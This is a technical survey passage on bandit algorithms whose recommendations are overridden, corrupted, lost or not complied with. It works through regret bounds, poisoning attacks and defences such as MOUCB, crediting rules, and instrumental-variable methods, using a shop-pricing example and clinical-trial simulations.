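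But Exp3's bound does little to explain why the shop is not earning 0.9 a day. Over 100,000 days the bound is 812. With the manager who always turns A into C, each recommendation of A or C earns 0.4 less than B, so Exp3 recommends those two prices at most about 2,030 times on average. Recommending A has the same result as recommending C, so at most about half of these recommendations, or 1,015, are for A. This manager has to step in more often than with UCB, but the shop still never posts A and loses at least 40,000.

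How far apart the two regrets can be depends on the rules that the learner never triggers. Let $D$ be the number of rounds in which the override rule would have changed the best action, whether or not the learner recommended it. Always recommending that action earns at most $D$ less than always executing it, so

$$R^{\text{exe}}_T \leq R^{\text{fix}}_T + D.$$

If the manager picks 500 of 10,000 days without regard to the recommendations and posts C on all of them, then $D$ is 500 and each of those days adds at most 0.8 to the regret. Exp3's regret on the executed actions is at most 257 + 400 = 657, so hidden overrides of this kind do little harm. In the example where every recommendation of A becomes C, $D$ is 100,000 and the bound is useless, even though the manager overrides the learner only about a thousand times.

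### Two shops with the same records

A cleverer algorithm would have the same problem, because the learner cannot tell from its data whether A earns little or is being replaced by C. In the first shop, A earns 0.9, but the manager changes the first $M$ recommendations of A to C. Suppose a second shop has no manager, and A earns 0.1 there with the same day-to-day variation as C. Until the learner has recommended A more than $M$ times, its records have the same distribution in both shops, and so do its recommendations.

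1. In the second shop B is best, and each recommendation of A costs 0.4. A learner with expected regret $R$ there recommends A at most $2.5R$ times on average.
2. Suppose $M$ is at least $5R$. By Markov's inequality, the learner reaches $M$ recommendations of A with probability at most one half.
3. So with probability at least one half, the learner in the first shop never posts A, and it loses at least 0.4 a day. Its expected regret is at least $0.2T$.

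The lower a learner's regret in the shop where A is bad, the fewer overrides it takes to keep the learner from discovering when A is good. To withstand $M$ overrides, the learner has to try A more than $M$ times even when A looks bad, and those trials add to its regret if A really is bad.

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) applies this reasoning to falsified rewards. If two actions have means that differ by $\Delta$, a learner with logarithmic regret tries the worse one only about $\log T/\Delta^2$ times. An adversary can therefore make the better action look worse for about that many rounds and keep the learner away from it for a long time afterwards. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) adapts earlier results to show more generally that if a learner has regret $R_T$ without interference, an attack of total size proportional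 to $R_T$ can make its regret linear.

*Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2021) proves a similar result for overrides when rewards also depend on circumstances the learner can observe, such as the weekday. The attacker knows the mean rewards and wants the learner to favour a target action, which must not be the worst action in any circumstance. Whenever the learner chooses another action, the attacker randomly executes either the target or the worst action, with probabilities that make the chosen action look slightly worse than the target in every circumstance. Any learner with sublinear regret then chooses the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds, so the share of rounds with an override also vanishes.

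### An attacker who has to learn too

The manager in the shop knew that C was the worst price. Liu and Lai (2020) describe an attack on UCB in which the attacker starts out knowing no more about the rewards than the learner does.

1. If the learner recommends the target action, the attacker leaves it alone.
2. If the learner recommends anything else, the attacker executes the action that currently has the smallest lower confidence bound, meaning its average reward minus an allowance for uncertainty.
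3. The attacker records the reward under the action that was really executed.

The attacker therefore has correct records and soon identifies the worst action. In the learner's records, the average reward of every action except the target drifts towards the worst action's mean, while the target's average stays close to its true mean. With high probability, UCB recommends the target in all but a logarithmic number of rounds, and the attacker needs a logarithmic number of overrides. The bound on the number of overrides falls as the gap between the target and the worst action widens, and it rises with the noise.

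For the shop, with B as the target and 100,000 days, their formula gives at most about 3,440 overrides, with probability at least 90%. A manager who knows the means needs about 150 overrides. Their simulation has ten actions and ten million rounds. The best action has a mean of 1.0, the target 0.2 and the worst 0.1. Over 20 trials, the attack made UCB choose the target very frequently.

The exception, as before, is a target that is the worst action, because overrides cannot make the other actions look worse than the target. If the target is C, the most a manager can do is make A and B look equally bad. UCB then divides its recommendations evenly, and the manager has to override two days in three for as long as the shop trades. Liu and Lai's theorem about this exception is much weaker than the example suggests. It rules out only attacks that use a logarithmic number of overrides and leave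 UCB fewer than about $T^\alpha$ rounds with other actions, where $\alpha < 9/(64K)$. With three prices, $\alpha$ is below 0.047, so $T^\alpha$ is less than 2 even over 100,000 rounds.

### MOUCB

Liu and Lai also propose a defence, MOUCB (maximum offset upper confidence bound), for a learner that knows an upper limit $M$ on the number of overrides. If the learner has recommended an action $N$ times, $M$ overrides can move its recorded average by at most $M/N$ times the gap between the best and worst means. MOUCB adds this amount to the action's bonus, so the learner does not rule out an action while overrides could explain its low average.

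The learner doesn't know the gap, so MOUCB begins by recommending every action $2M$ times. At least half of each action's record is then genuine, which is enough to bound the gap from the recorded averages. After that it picks the action with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_a + \beta(N_a) + \frac{2M}{N_a}\max_{i,j}\big(\hat\mu_i - \hat\mu_j + \beta(N_i) + \beta(N_j)\big),$$

where $\beta(N)$ is an allowance for noise that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Ignoring factors that depend on the number of actions and their gaps, the regret on the executed actions is of order $\max(\log T, M)$ with high probability.

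If the shop's owner knows that the manager will step in at most 150 times, the program spends 900 days on the opening trials, which would cost 360 in profit without overrides. The bound on its total loss over 100,000 days is about 1,330, compared with UCB's loss of 40,120. In Liu and Lai's simulation, the attacker could override at most 2,000 actions, and MOUCB used a limit of 3,000. Even when the attacker knew the true means, MOUCB chose the best action almost as often as UCB did without an attack. Under the same attacks, UCB's regret grew linearly.

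Choosing $M$, the limit on overrides, is difficult. A shop may have a policy on how often staff can intervene, but an attacker won't disclose how often it will. Setting $M$ too low voids the guarantee, while setting it too high wastes money on opening trials. In a run of 10,000 days, a limit of 1,667 would use up every day on opening trials.

### Borrowing from the theory of corrupted rewards

Many more results exist for falsified rewards than for hidden overrides, and some of them apply to both. If the learner recommends $a$ and a hidden override executes $b$, the learner sees $r_t(b)$ as if it were the reward of $a$, an error of at most 1. So $m$ overrides amount to a total corruption $C$ of at most $m$. A theorem that bounds regret under any corruption up to $C$ therefore bounds the regret of the recommendations, with $m$ in place of $C$. The regret of the executed actions is at most $m$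 higher.

But the theorem must allow an adversary who sees the current action. The literature calls such an adversary strong, and one who has to commit before the learner draws its action weak or medium. Wang and colleagues show that a strong adversary can hide the best action by lowering its reward only when the learner picks it, while a weak adversary has to lower that reward in every round, because the learner might pick the action in any of them.

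For overrides, the weak and strong models differ in what counts towards the budget. The manager who turns A into C could write the rule down before the program draws its price. But under the weak model, the budget is the sum over all rounds of the largest change the rule would make to any action's reward, which is 80,000 in the shop. The strong model's budget includes only changes to rewards that the learner observed, which total 120 with UCB. A bound in terms of $m$, the number of overrides that actually occur, therefore has to come from the strong model. The weak model suits a manager who chooses which days to override without looking at the recommendation.

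*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) notes that regret can be computed with or without counting the corruption as part of the reward. For overrides, we already have both measures. Counting only true rewards gives the regret of the recommendations, while counting the altered rewards gives the regret against the best fixed recommendation. The second measure can depend less on the amount of corruption, $C$. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, proves that it is of order $\log K/\Delta + \sqrt{C\log K/\Delta}$ under full feedback, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two best actions. When only true rewards count, a term proportional to $C$ is unavoidable.

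The table gives the main bounds under bandit feedback, leaving out constants. $C$ is the strong measure and $C'$ the weak one.

| Rewards | Adversary | Learner knows the limit on corruption | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed distributions | strong | yes | $\sum_a \log T/\Delta_a + KC$ |
| Fixed distributions | strong | no | $\sqrt{KT} + KC^2$, times logarithms |
| Arbitrary | strong | yes | $\sqrt{KT\log K} + KC\log T$ |
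| Fixed distributions | weak | no | $\sum_a \log^2 T/\Delta_a + KC'$ |

The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues. When the limit is known, their algorithm tries all remaining actions equally often and drops one only when its record is too poor for noise and corruption together to explain. This is the same allowance that MOUCB uses. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a loss of order $KC$, and their construction works for overrides too. Suppose one unknown action earns 1 and the rest earn 0, and the overrider replaces the good action the first $m$ times the learner recommends it. The learner then sees only zeros until it has recommended the good action more than $m$ times. In the first $mK/2$ rounds, it can recommend fewer than half the actions that often, so for some choice of the good action it has probably earned nothing in those rounds.

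The regret guarantee is much weaker when the learner doesn't know the limit. Wang and colleagues' algorithm for this case works in phases, each twice as long as the one before and designed for half as much corruption. A late phase may wrongly discard the best action, but by then the other surviving actions are nearly as good. Not knowing the limit changes the corruption term in the regret bound from $KC$ to $KC^2$. With three prices and 150 overrides, $KC$ is 450 and $KC^2$ is 67,500, which is too large to be useful in a run of 100,000 days. They show that the square is unavoidable in a bound of this form. If an algorithm's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T} + C^\beta$, then $\beta$ must be at least 2, because an attack of about $\sqrt{T}$ is enough to make its regret linear.

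Against a weak adversary, the learner can protect itself by randomising, without knowing the limit. The last row gives the bound for BARBAR, an algorithm from *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019). In that setting, the adversary knows the learner's past choices and the current rewards, but not the current choice. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) removes the factor $K$ from the corruption term. BARBAR used observed rewards to set the length of each stage, which gave the adversary some control over the schedule. The new version mostly fixes the lengths in advance. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) reaches order $\log T + C'$, which matches the lower bound. None of these results protects the shop from a manager who reads the recommendation before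 deciding whether to override it.

The third row is closest to Exp3's setting, because the rewards can be arbitrary. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) describes this 2020 result in its survey of earlier work. The result assumes that the true rewards don't depend on the learner's choices.

Di and Gu also explain why dividing rewards by small probabilities leaves plain Exp3 vulnerable. If the program posts A one day in twenty and the manager changes it to C only on those days, each override lowers Exp3's running estimate for A by 0.8/0.05 = 16. An adversary who cannot see the draw can't target only those days, so the large weights average out.

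Their own algorithm replaces the inverse probabilities with weights that limit how far one false reward can move an estimate. They analyze it for linear bandits, where $d$ numbers describe each action and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. With $K$ actions, they prove that its regret is of order $\sqrt{dT\log K} + dC$ up to logarithmic factors, even if the rewards depend on past choices. The first term matches the best known rate without corruption, and the second matches the lower bound for the corruption term. The learner must again know an upper bound on $C$. If nothing links the rewards of different actions, $d$ is about $K$, and the regret bound has the same form as the one in the third row.

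### Lost messages

Random failures can be far more frequent than an attacker's overrides and still do less harm. Suppose each message from the learner to a device gets lost with probability $e$, independently of everything else. The expected number of lost messages is then $eT$. *Learning for Bandits under Action Erasures* points out that methods for corrupted rewards guarantee nothing here, because the corruption grows linearly with time. But lost messages have a known pattern that the learner can plan around.

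Much depends on what the device does when no message arrives. If it picks one of the $K$ actions at random, the expected reward after recommending $a$ is

$$(1-e)\mu_a + \frac{e}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k.$$

The best action still looks best, so the learner can find it. (The paper says that the gaps between actions stay the same, but its formula multiplies them by $1-e$.) However, the device keeps departing from the best action. With $e = 0.2$, a shop whose program always recommends A would lose 0.08 a day forever. A fixed fallback action causes the same problem unless it is the best one.

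If the device instead repeats the last action it received, these losses stop once the learner has settled on A, because a lost message then changes nothing. But learning becomes harder, because today's reward may come from a recommendation sent one or more days ago. The rewards that follow a recommendation therefore depend on what the learner sent before, which violates UCB's assumption that each action has one reward distribution.

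The paper's remedy works with any bandit algorithm. The learner sends each chosen action $\alpha = \lceil 2\ln T/\ln(1/e)\rceil$ times in a row and gives the algorithm only the last reward. That reward is wrong only if all $\alpha$ messages got lost, which has probability at most $1/T^2$. With $e = 0.2$ and 100,000 rounds, $\alpha$ is 15, so the algorithm makes about 6,700 decisions instead of 100,000. If the original algorithm has regret at most $R(T)$ over $T$ rounds, the total is at most

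$$2\alpha R\big(\lceil T/\alpha\rceil\big) + \alpha + 1.$$

When $R$ grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the repetition multiplies regret by about $1/\sqrt{1-e}$, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. The multiplier is about 1.1 if 20% of messages are lost and 10 if 99% are lost.

An algorithm that rarely changes its action does better. The paper modifies successive elimination, which tries all remaining actions in long batches and drops the poor ones after each batch. The modified version starts with longer batches and ignores the first half of the rewards for each action in a batch, by which time the message has almost certainly arrived. Its regret is of order

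$$\sqrt{KT} + \frac{K}{1-e}$$

up to logarithms, and no algorithm can improve on this order. With three actions, 100,000 rounds and $e = 0.99$, the two terms are about 548 and 300, whereas a factor of 10 would turn 548 into 5,480.

*Does Feedback Help in Bandits with Arm Erasures?* proves that telling the learner which messages were lost does not improve the best possible order of regret. Suppose one action earns 1 and the others nothing. In the first $K/(4(1-e))$ rounds, only about $K/4$ messages arrive on average, so the device has probably not tried the good action yet, even if the learner knows which messages were lost.

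This feedback is still useful in practice because the learner can stop repeating an action as soon as one message arrives. The learner doesn't need to know $e$ or assume that $e$ stays constant. Without the feedback, it has to repeat every message enough times to allow for an unlucky streak.

In *Multi-Agent Bandit Learning through Heterogeneous Action Erasure Channels*, Hanna, Karakas and colleagues (2023) extend the model to one learner that directs several devices, each with its own rate of lost messages. They warn that ordinary successive elimination can drop the best action in an early batch because rewards are misattributed, which makes its regret linear. Repetition again solves this, but the learner also has to divide the work among the devices. A device with a poor connection wastes many rounds before its first reliable reward, and every device has to wait for the slowest before the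 next batch can start. Their algorithm schedules the trials to shorten that wait, and its regret grows sublinearly.

### Commands that turn into other commands

*Best-Arm Identification with Noisy Actuation* (Karakas, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sends command $i$ to a device, which receives it as command $j$ with a fixed probability $W(j \mid i)$. The learner sees the reward but not the command that arrived. It aims to identify the best action with high confidence in as few rounds as possible, so the results concern the number of rounds instead of regret.

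If the device executes what it receives, the average reward after command $i$ is a mixture of the means of several actions, $\sum_j W(j \mid i)\mu_j$. A learner that knows $W$ can't always undo the mixing. For example, it can't if four actions form a ring and each command is equally likely to arrive correctly or as the next one around the ring.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
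| True means, first case | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| True means, second case | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Average reward after the command, both cases | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Action 1 is best in the first case and action 4 in the second, but the learner's averages are the same in both. If rewards are 1 or 0, as with a sale or no sale, the data has the same distribution in the two cases, so the learner cannot tell them apart, however much data it collects.

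Without such an exact tie, the learner can succeed but may need far more data. The number of rounds grows by a factor of up to about $1/\sigma_{\min}^2$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix $W$. The smaller $\sigma_{\min}$ is, the closer the mixing comes to destroying information. With an even number of actions in the ring and an error probability of $\varepsilon$, $\sigma_{\min}$ is $|1-2\varepsilon|$. If 40% of commands are replaced by the next action in the ring, the learner may need up to about 25 times as many rounds.

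A device that can decode messages avoids this. With six actions in a ring, the learner can send only even-numbered commands in even rounds and only odd-numbered ones in odd rounds. If a device programmed with this schedule receives command 3 in an even round, the learner must have sent 2. The learner sometimes has to wait a round for the action it wants, so the number of rounds at most doubles, however high the error rate. With five actions, a code that uses two commands per action achieves the same result. If the device can also store and carry out plans lasting several rounds, the slowdown falls to a fixed number of extra rounds. No such code exists if every pair of commands can arrive as the same command, as in a ring of three actions.

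When the device cannot decode, earning a high reward is easier than identifying the best action. In the four-action example, command 4 has the highest average reward in both cases, so Exp3 would come to favour it and have low regret against the best fixed recommendation, without ever identifying the best action.

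## Visible overrides and which action gets the credit

If the program finds out each evening which price the shop posted, it no longer has to enter C's profits in A's record. Suppose the manager posts C instead of A the first 150 times the program recommends A, and then stops. Over 100,000 days, these overrides cost the shop about 40,000 if they are hidden. If they are visible, UCB can enter each profit of 0.1 under C. A still has no record, so UCB keeps recommending it, and the shop first posts A on day 151. The shop then loses about 180 in total, 120 from the overrides and 60 from ordinary trials of B.

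The same bookkeeping fails if the manager never stops overriding A. A price with no record has an unlimited uncertainty bonus, so UCB recommends A every day, the manager posts C every day, and the shop earns 0.1 a day forever. A program that wrongly attributed these low profits to A would move to B and earn 0.5 a day. So visible overrides help only if the learner uses the extra information correctly, and how to do that depends on why the overrides happen.

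### Three rules for giving credit

Della Penna and colleagues compare three rules for a bandit algorithm that sees both the reward and the executed action.

- Recommendation crediting enters the reward under the recommended action and ignores the override.
- Execution crediting enters the reward under the executed action.
- Agreement-only crediting enters the reward if the recommended and executed actions are the same, and otherwise discards it.

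Recommendation crediting treats visible overrides as if they were hidden, so it keeps the usual bound on regret against the best fixed recommendation. The other two rules lack this guarantee, but they can learn faster.

Suppose a treatment raises everyone's chance of recovery from 0.5 to 0.7. Half the patients follow the algorithm's advice, a quarter always take the treatment and a quarter never do. Recovery rates are then 65% among patients advised to take the treatment and 55% among those advised against it. Recommendation crediting therefore measures a gap of 0.1, while execution crediting measures the full 0.2. The number of patients needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so recommendation crediting needs about four times as many. Execution crediting also outperforms agreement-only crediting here, because it uses data from the patients who ignored the advice.

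But execution crediting can also fail completely. Suppose patients always recover with the treatment and never without it, but every patient does the opposite of what the algorithm recommends. Execution crediting correctly records that the treatment works, so the algorithm recommends it, every patient refuses, and nobody recovers. If the algorithm had advised against the treatment, everyone would have recovered. Agreement-only crediting learns nothing from these patients, because the recommended and executed actions never agree.

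### A harmful treatment with a good record

Della Penna and colleagues' other example is more realistic than a population that always disobeys. Half the patients are rich and healthy, and always take a certain treatment. The other half are poor and less healthy, and take it only if the algorithm recommends it. The treatment lowers everyone's chance of a good outcome by 0.25, from 1 to 0.75 for the rich and from 0.5 to 0.25 for the poor.

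If the algorithm recommends the treatment to a random half of the patients, the three rules record these average outcomes:

| Crediting rule | Treatment | No treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Execution | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Agreement-only | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only recommendation crediting ranks treatment and no treatment correctly. Under execution crediting, the treatment's record includes all the rich patients, and the record for no treatment includes only poor ones. As the algorithm recommends the treatment more often, more poor patients take it and the treatment's average falls towards 0.5, but never below. An algorithm that ends up recommending the treatment to everyone loses 0.125 per patient, or 1,250 over 10,000 patients.

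Agreement-only crediting does not solve the problem, because a patient who takes a recommended treatment might have taken it anyway. With these numbers, it produces an exact tie, and it would favour the treatment if slightly more than half the patients were rich. In a simulation of this example, both rules did much worse than recommendation crediting.

*What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* (Della Penna, 2026) simulates a similar trap. UCB settled on a recommendation worth 0.66 per patient under both execution crediting and agreement-only crediting. With recommendation crediting, it found the best recommendation, worth 0.81.

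A shop can have the same problem. Suppose it can charge a high price or a low price, and demand is strong on half the days.

| | Profit on strong days | Profit on weak days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High price | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Low price | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 |

The manager can tell strong days from weak ones, but the program can't. She posts the high price on strong days and accepts the program's price on weak ones. The program should therefore always recommend the low price, which would earn the shop 0.75 a day.

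With execution crediting, the low price averages 0.6, because the shop never posts it on a strong day. If the program has recommended both prices equally often, the high price averages 0.73. Even if the program always recommended the high price, that average would fall only to 0.65. Because of the manager's good judgement, the program learns that high prices sell. It ends up recommending the high price almost every day, which is a mistake on weak days, and the shop loses about 1,000 over 10,000 days.

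This is confounding, because what the manager knows about demand affects both the price and the profit. Agreement-only crediting also ranks the prices in the wrong order here, giving 0.65 for the high price and 0.6 for the low one.

### Hybrids of the three rules

A learner doesn't know in advance whether the overrides are confounded. Della Penna and colleagues therefore propose two algorithms that use all three rules.

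Their hierarchical bandit runs three learners, one for each crediting rule, and a fourth that uses Exp3 to choose which of them to follow in each round. If those three also use Exp3, a theorem guarantees that the total loss exceeds that of the learners with execution and agreement-only crediting by at most order $\sqrt{T}$, and that the regret against any single recommendation is at most of order $\sqrt{TK\log K}$.

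The second guarantee is doubtful. Its proof applies Exp3's usual bound at both levels, but the learner with recommendation crediting updates only when the top learner follows it. If this learner does badly at first, the top learner may follow it so rarely that it gets too little data to improve. Agarwal, Luo and colleagues (2016), in *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms*, point out that Exp3 can make the probability of following a learner exponentially small. Adding enough random choices to prevent this raises the regret to order $T^{2/3}$. Their own algorithm, Corral, reduces the regret to order $\sqrt{T}$ by exploring more and by adjusting its learning rate for any learner it has rarely followed.

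The other hybrid, ThompsonBounded, builds on Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over each action's average reward, draws one value from each distribution, and recommends the action with the highest draw. ThompsonBounded gets two independent recommendations from a Thompson sampler with recommendation crediting. If they agree, it follows the sampler, and if they differ, it follows the hierarchical bandit. When the sampler picks a wrong action with probability $p$, the two recommendations differ with probability at most $2p$. ThompsonBounded therefore follows the hierarchical bandit less often as $p$ falls, and its regret against the best fixed recommendation stays of order $\log T$ if patients are independent draws from one population.

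Della Penna and colleagues tested the hybrids on data from the International Stroke Trial, which randomly assigned about 19,400 patients to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. Each simulated run had 10,000 patients. For each simulated patient, the simulation drew one real patient from the treatment group and one from the control group, and the algorithm's recommendation determined which of the two outcomes the algorithm was given. The table shows how many more patients survived for 14 days than under random assignment, averaged over 2,000 runs.

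| Algorithm | Extra survivals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical bandit | 9.2 | 8.3 to 10.0 |
| ThompsonBounded | 8.9 | 8.1 to 9.7 |
| Thompson sampling, the best method that ignores compliance | 7.9 | 7.2 to 8.7 |

An improvement of about one life in 10,000 patients is small, and the intervals overlap. The version of the hierarchical bandit that reached 9.2 used a simple rule called epsilon-greedy in its lower learners, so the theorem about Exp3 does not cover it. The simulation also required a guess about which treatment noncompliant patients received, which for aspirin was the opposite of their assignment.

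Plain execution crediting did better than both hybrids, so confounding apparently did little harm in this trial. The hybrids give up some of that gain to protect against confounding.

### Learning the overrides separately

Stirn and Jebara (2018), in *Thompson Sampling for Noncompliant Bandits*, propose learning two things at once. One is the probability $P_{za}$ that recommendation $z$ leads to action $a$, and the other is the average reward $\mu_a$ of each executed action. The expected reward of recommending $z$ is then

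$$g_z = \sum_a P_{za}\,\mu_a.$$

Their Thompson sampler draws plausible values for both and recommends the action with the highest $g_z$. This handles patients who do the opposite of what they are advised. The algorithm learns that the treatment works and that patients take it when advised against it, so it advises against the treatment.

The table gives average regret in simulations with two actions and two kinds of patient that the learner could tell apart. Regret is the shortfall against the best recommendation for each kind of patient.

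| Patients' response to advice | Ignores overrides | Agreement-only | Learns the overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow it | 10.2 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Always do the opposite | 11.2 | 398.5 | 11.9 |
| Follow it 60–70% of the time | 24.6 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Follow it 30–40% of the time | 19.5 | 233.6 | 5.7 |

With two actions, ordinary Thompson sampling does worse when overrides are random, because they bring the average rewards of the two recommendations closer together. Stirn and Jebara prove that, in this case, random overrides can only increase a standard bound on its regret. With more actions, the bound can also fall, for example if every recommendation leads to the best action.

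They also tried inferring the executed actions when overrides are hidden. The data then determine only the $g_z$, and many combinations of $P$ and $\mu$ fit them. When patients followed the advice 60–70% of the time, this version had a median regret of 6.2 but an average of 32.4, because some runs had very high regret.

In a simulation of 20,000 stroke patients, the version with visible overrides performed best on short-term survival, long-term survival and recovery. But the simulated outcomes depended only on the treatment actually taken, so the simulation could not reveal any harm from confounding. In the example of the rich and poor patients, this algorithm would recommend the harmful treatment, because it estimates $\mu$ by execution crediting.

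### Using the recommendation as an instrument

Kallus uses the same equation but works backwards. The learner can estimate $g_z$ reliably, because it chooses recommendations without knowing anything about the patient's health. It can also count how often each recommendation leads to each treatment, which gives $P$. If $P$ is invertible, the average reward of each treatment is

$$\mu = P^{-1}g.$$

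For the rich and poor patients, a recommendation to take the treatment leads to an average outcome of 0.5, and everyone takes it. So $\mu_{\text{treatment}} = 0.5$. A recommendation against it leads to an average of 0.625, and half the patients take it anyway:

$$0.625 = 0.5\times 0.5 + 0.5\times\mu_{\text{none}}.$$

This gives $\mu_{\text{none}} = 0.75$, which is exactly the average outcome if nobody took the treatment.

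Statisticians call a recommendation used in this way an instrumental variable, so Kallus calls the problem an instrument-armed bandit. The method requires a condition he calls homogeneity, which means that the average difference in outcome between any two treatments is the same for all types of patients, however they respond to advice. Rich patients can be healthier than poor patients, as long as the treatment changes both groups' outcomes by the same amount.

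Under this condition the same treatment is best for everyone, including the compliers. Kallus recommends minimising compliers' regret in clinical trials. Two of his algorithms usually recommend the treatment with the highest estimated $\mu$, but keep trying the others at a decreasing rate. He proves that compliers' regret then grows only logarithmically. The right rate depends on the gaps between treatments and on how close $P$ is to being non-invertible, neither of which the learner knows. A third algorithm estimates the rate from the data but has no guarantee.

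In one simulated run with five treatments, Kallus's algorithms had low compliers' regret and linear regret against the best fixed recommendation. UCB with recommendation crediting had the opposite result, while UCB with execution crediting had linear regret on both measures.

The inversion becomes unreliable when recommendations barely affect what people do. If advice changes the treatment of only 2% of patients, the learner must divide the difference in outcomes by 0.02, so an error of 0.01 in that difference becomes an error of 0.5. Della Penna's BRACE algorithm therefore inverts the estimated matrix only when it has enough data to limit this error, and otherwise abstains from naming a best treatment. In ten simulated runs with very weak compliance and a small difference between treatments, BRACE abstained, while the other methods chose the wrong treatment in about 10% to 70% of runs. This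 caution increases regret when the problem is easy. In one such case, BRACE had a regret of 167 when searching for the best recommendation, compared with 0.95 for UCB with execution crediting.

*Efficient Adaptive Experimentation with Noncompliance* (2025) addresses a related problem with two treatments, where the aim is to estimate the average effect accurately instead of keeping regret low. The experimenter varies how often to recommend each treatment to different kinds of patient to make the estimate as precise as possible.

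The shop with strong and weak days violates homogeneity, because the high price earns 0.1 more than the low price on strong days and 0.2 less on weak ones. Inverting the matrix gives estimates of 0.65 for the high price and 0.85 for the low one. The difference of 0.2 is correct for weak days, the only days the program controls. But an owner who dismissed the manager and always posted the low price would earn 0.7 a day, not the estimated 0.85.

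### Dividing by the probability of execution

Another repair is to change the probability that Exp3 divides by. In place of the probability of recommending an action, the program uses the probability of its execution:

$$q_t(a) = \sum_{a'} p_t(a')\,\Pr\big(\phi_t(a') = a\big).$$

This adds up all the ways in which $a$ could be executed, whether or not the learner recommended it. The estimated reward is

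$$\hat r_t(a) = \begin{cases} r_t(a)/q_t(a) & \text{if } b_t = a,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the choice of executed action is independent of the rewards, given the past, then the estimate equals $r_t(a)/q_t(a)$ with probability $q_t(a)$. Its average is therefore

$$q_t(a)\cdot\frac{r_t(a)}{q_t(a)} = r_t(a).$$

Suppose the original shop's program recommends A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each. The manager randomly changes four in five recommendations of A to C. The shop then posts A on 10% of days, B on 25% and C on 65%. Each profit of 0.9 from A is divided by A's 10% chance of being posted and counts as 9, so A's estimate averages 0.9, as it should. If the program credited the executed price but divided by the probability of recommending it, the estimates would average 0.18 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.26 for C, so A would have the lowest estimate even though it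 is the best price.

Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2015), in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, use the same correction for learners that may see the rewards of actions other than the one they chose. They divide by the probability of observing an action's loss, and show that the estimate varies more as this probability falls. With Exp3 running on losses, the usual proof bounds the expected regret of the recommendations by

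$$\frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a \frac{p_t(a)}{q_t(a)},$$

where the ratio is averaged over the learner's possible histories. Without overrides, $p_t(a)$ equals $q_t(a)$ and the inner sum is $K$. If every recommendation takes effect with probability at least $c$, the inner sum is at most $K/c$, and a suitable step size gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{2TK\ln K}{c}}.$$

For the manager who draws lots, $c$ is 0.2, so the bound over 10,000 days is 574 instead of 257.

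This repair makes the program recommend the price that would be best if the shop posted it. But while the manager keeps overriding, recommending A earns 0.26 a day on average, compared with 0.5 for B. So the regret against the best fixed recommendation grows linearly, as it did for Hedge with full feedback. The weighting is useful if the manager will eventually stop overriding or if the owner wants to know whether the manager should stop. Otherwise the program should use recommendation crediting.

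### Known probabilities and private information

The program needs the value of $q_t(a)$, which must be positive. It has its own probabilities $p_t$, but the manager's intervention rate may be unknown. *Learning on the Edge* (2022) studies learners whose feedback arrives at random with unknown probabilities. Its algorithm first tries the actions in turn to estimate those probabilities, then uses the estimates to learn which action is best. This works if the probabilities stay fixed and are not too small. If some action's reward is visible with probability below roughly $K^3/T$, ignoring logarithms, every algorithm can have linear regret.

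The other condition is that the overrider has no private information about the outcome. Lost messages satisfy this condition if the link fails regardless of what each action would earn, but the manager who recognises strong days violates it. If her program recommends the high and low prices equally often, the shop posts the high price on 75% of days and the low one on 25%. Dividing by these probabilities gives estimates of 0.73 and 0.6, the same misleading averages as before. The weighting corrects for how often the shop posts each price, but not for which days the manager chooses.

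She could report each evening whether demand was strong, and the program could then calculate separate probabilities for strong and weak days. But on strong days the probability of the low price is zero, so the program would never learn what the low price earns on those days.

A lottery would satisfy both conditions. Each morning, with probability 0.1, the shop requires the manager to accept the program's price. The program updates only on these days and divides each profit by $0.1\,p_t(a)$. The manager's private information no longer matters, because the lottery alone decides which days count. Over 10,000 days, the regret of the recommendations is at most about 812 with three prices, and less with two. However, the shop can't use the manager's expertise on lottery days. Once the program has settled on the low price, the shop posts it on about 500 strong days when she would have posted the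 high one, and loses about 50.

Another approach is to ask the overrider what they want to do before the learner chooses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an example by Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in which gamblers choose between two slot machines. Two hidden factors influence both the machine a gambler prefers and the payout. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the machines' average payouts look the same, even though the better machine depends on the gambler's preference. An ordinary learner has linear regret compared with one that picks the better machine for each preference. The learner can fix this by recording the preference first and learning each machine's average payout separately for each preference. Past records show what gamblers earned by following their preferences, but the learner has to overrule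 some gamblers to find out what the other machine would have paid.

The shop could do the same if the manager wrote down her intended price each morning. Della Penna and colleagues object that overruling a doctor or patient is often impossible or unethical. It is also not always desirable. In their example, each of two treatments works for only half the patients, and only the clinician can tell which half a patient belongs to. Recommending that the clinician use her own judgement cures everyone, while any rule the algorithm could apply without knowing what she knows cures half.

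### A price the manager always blocks

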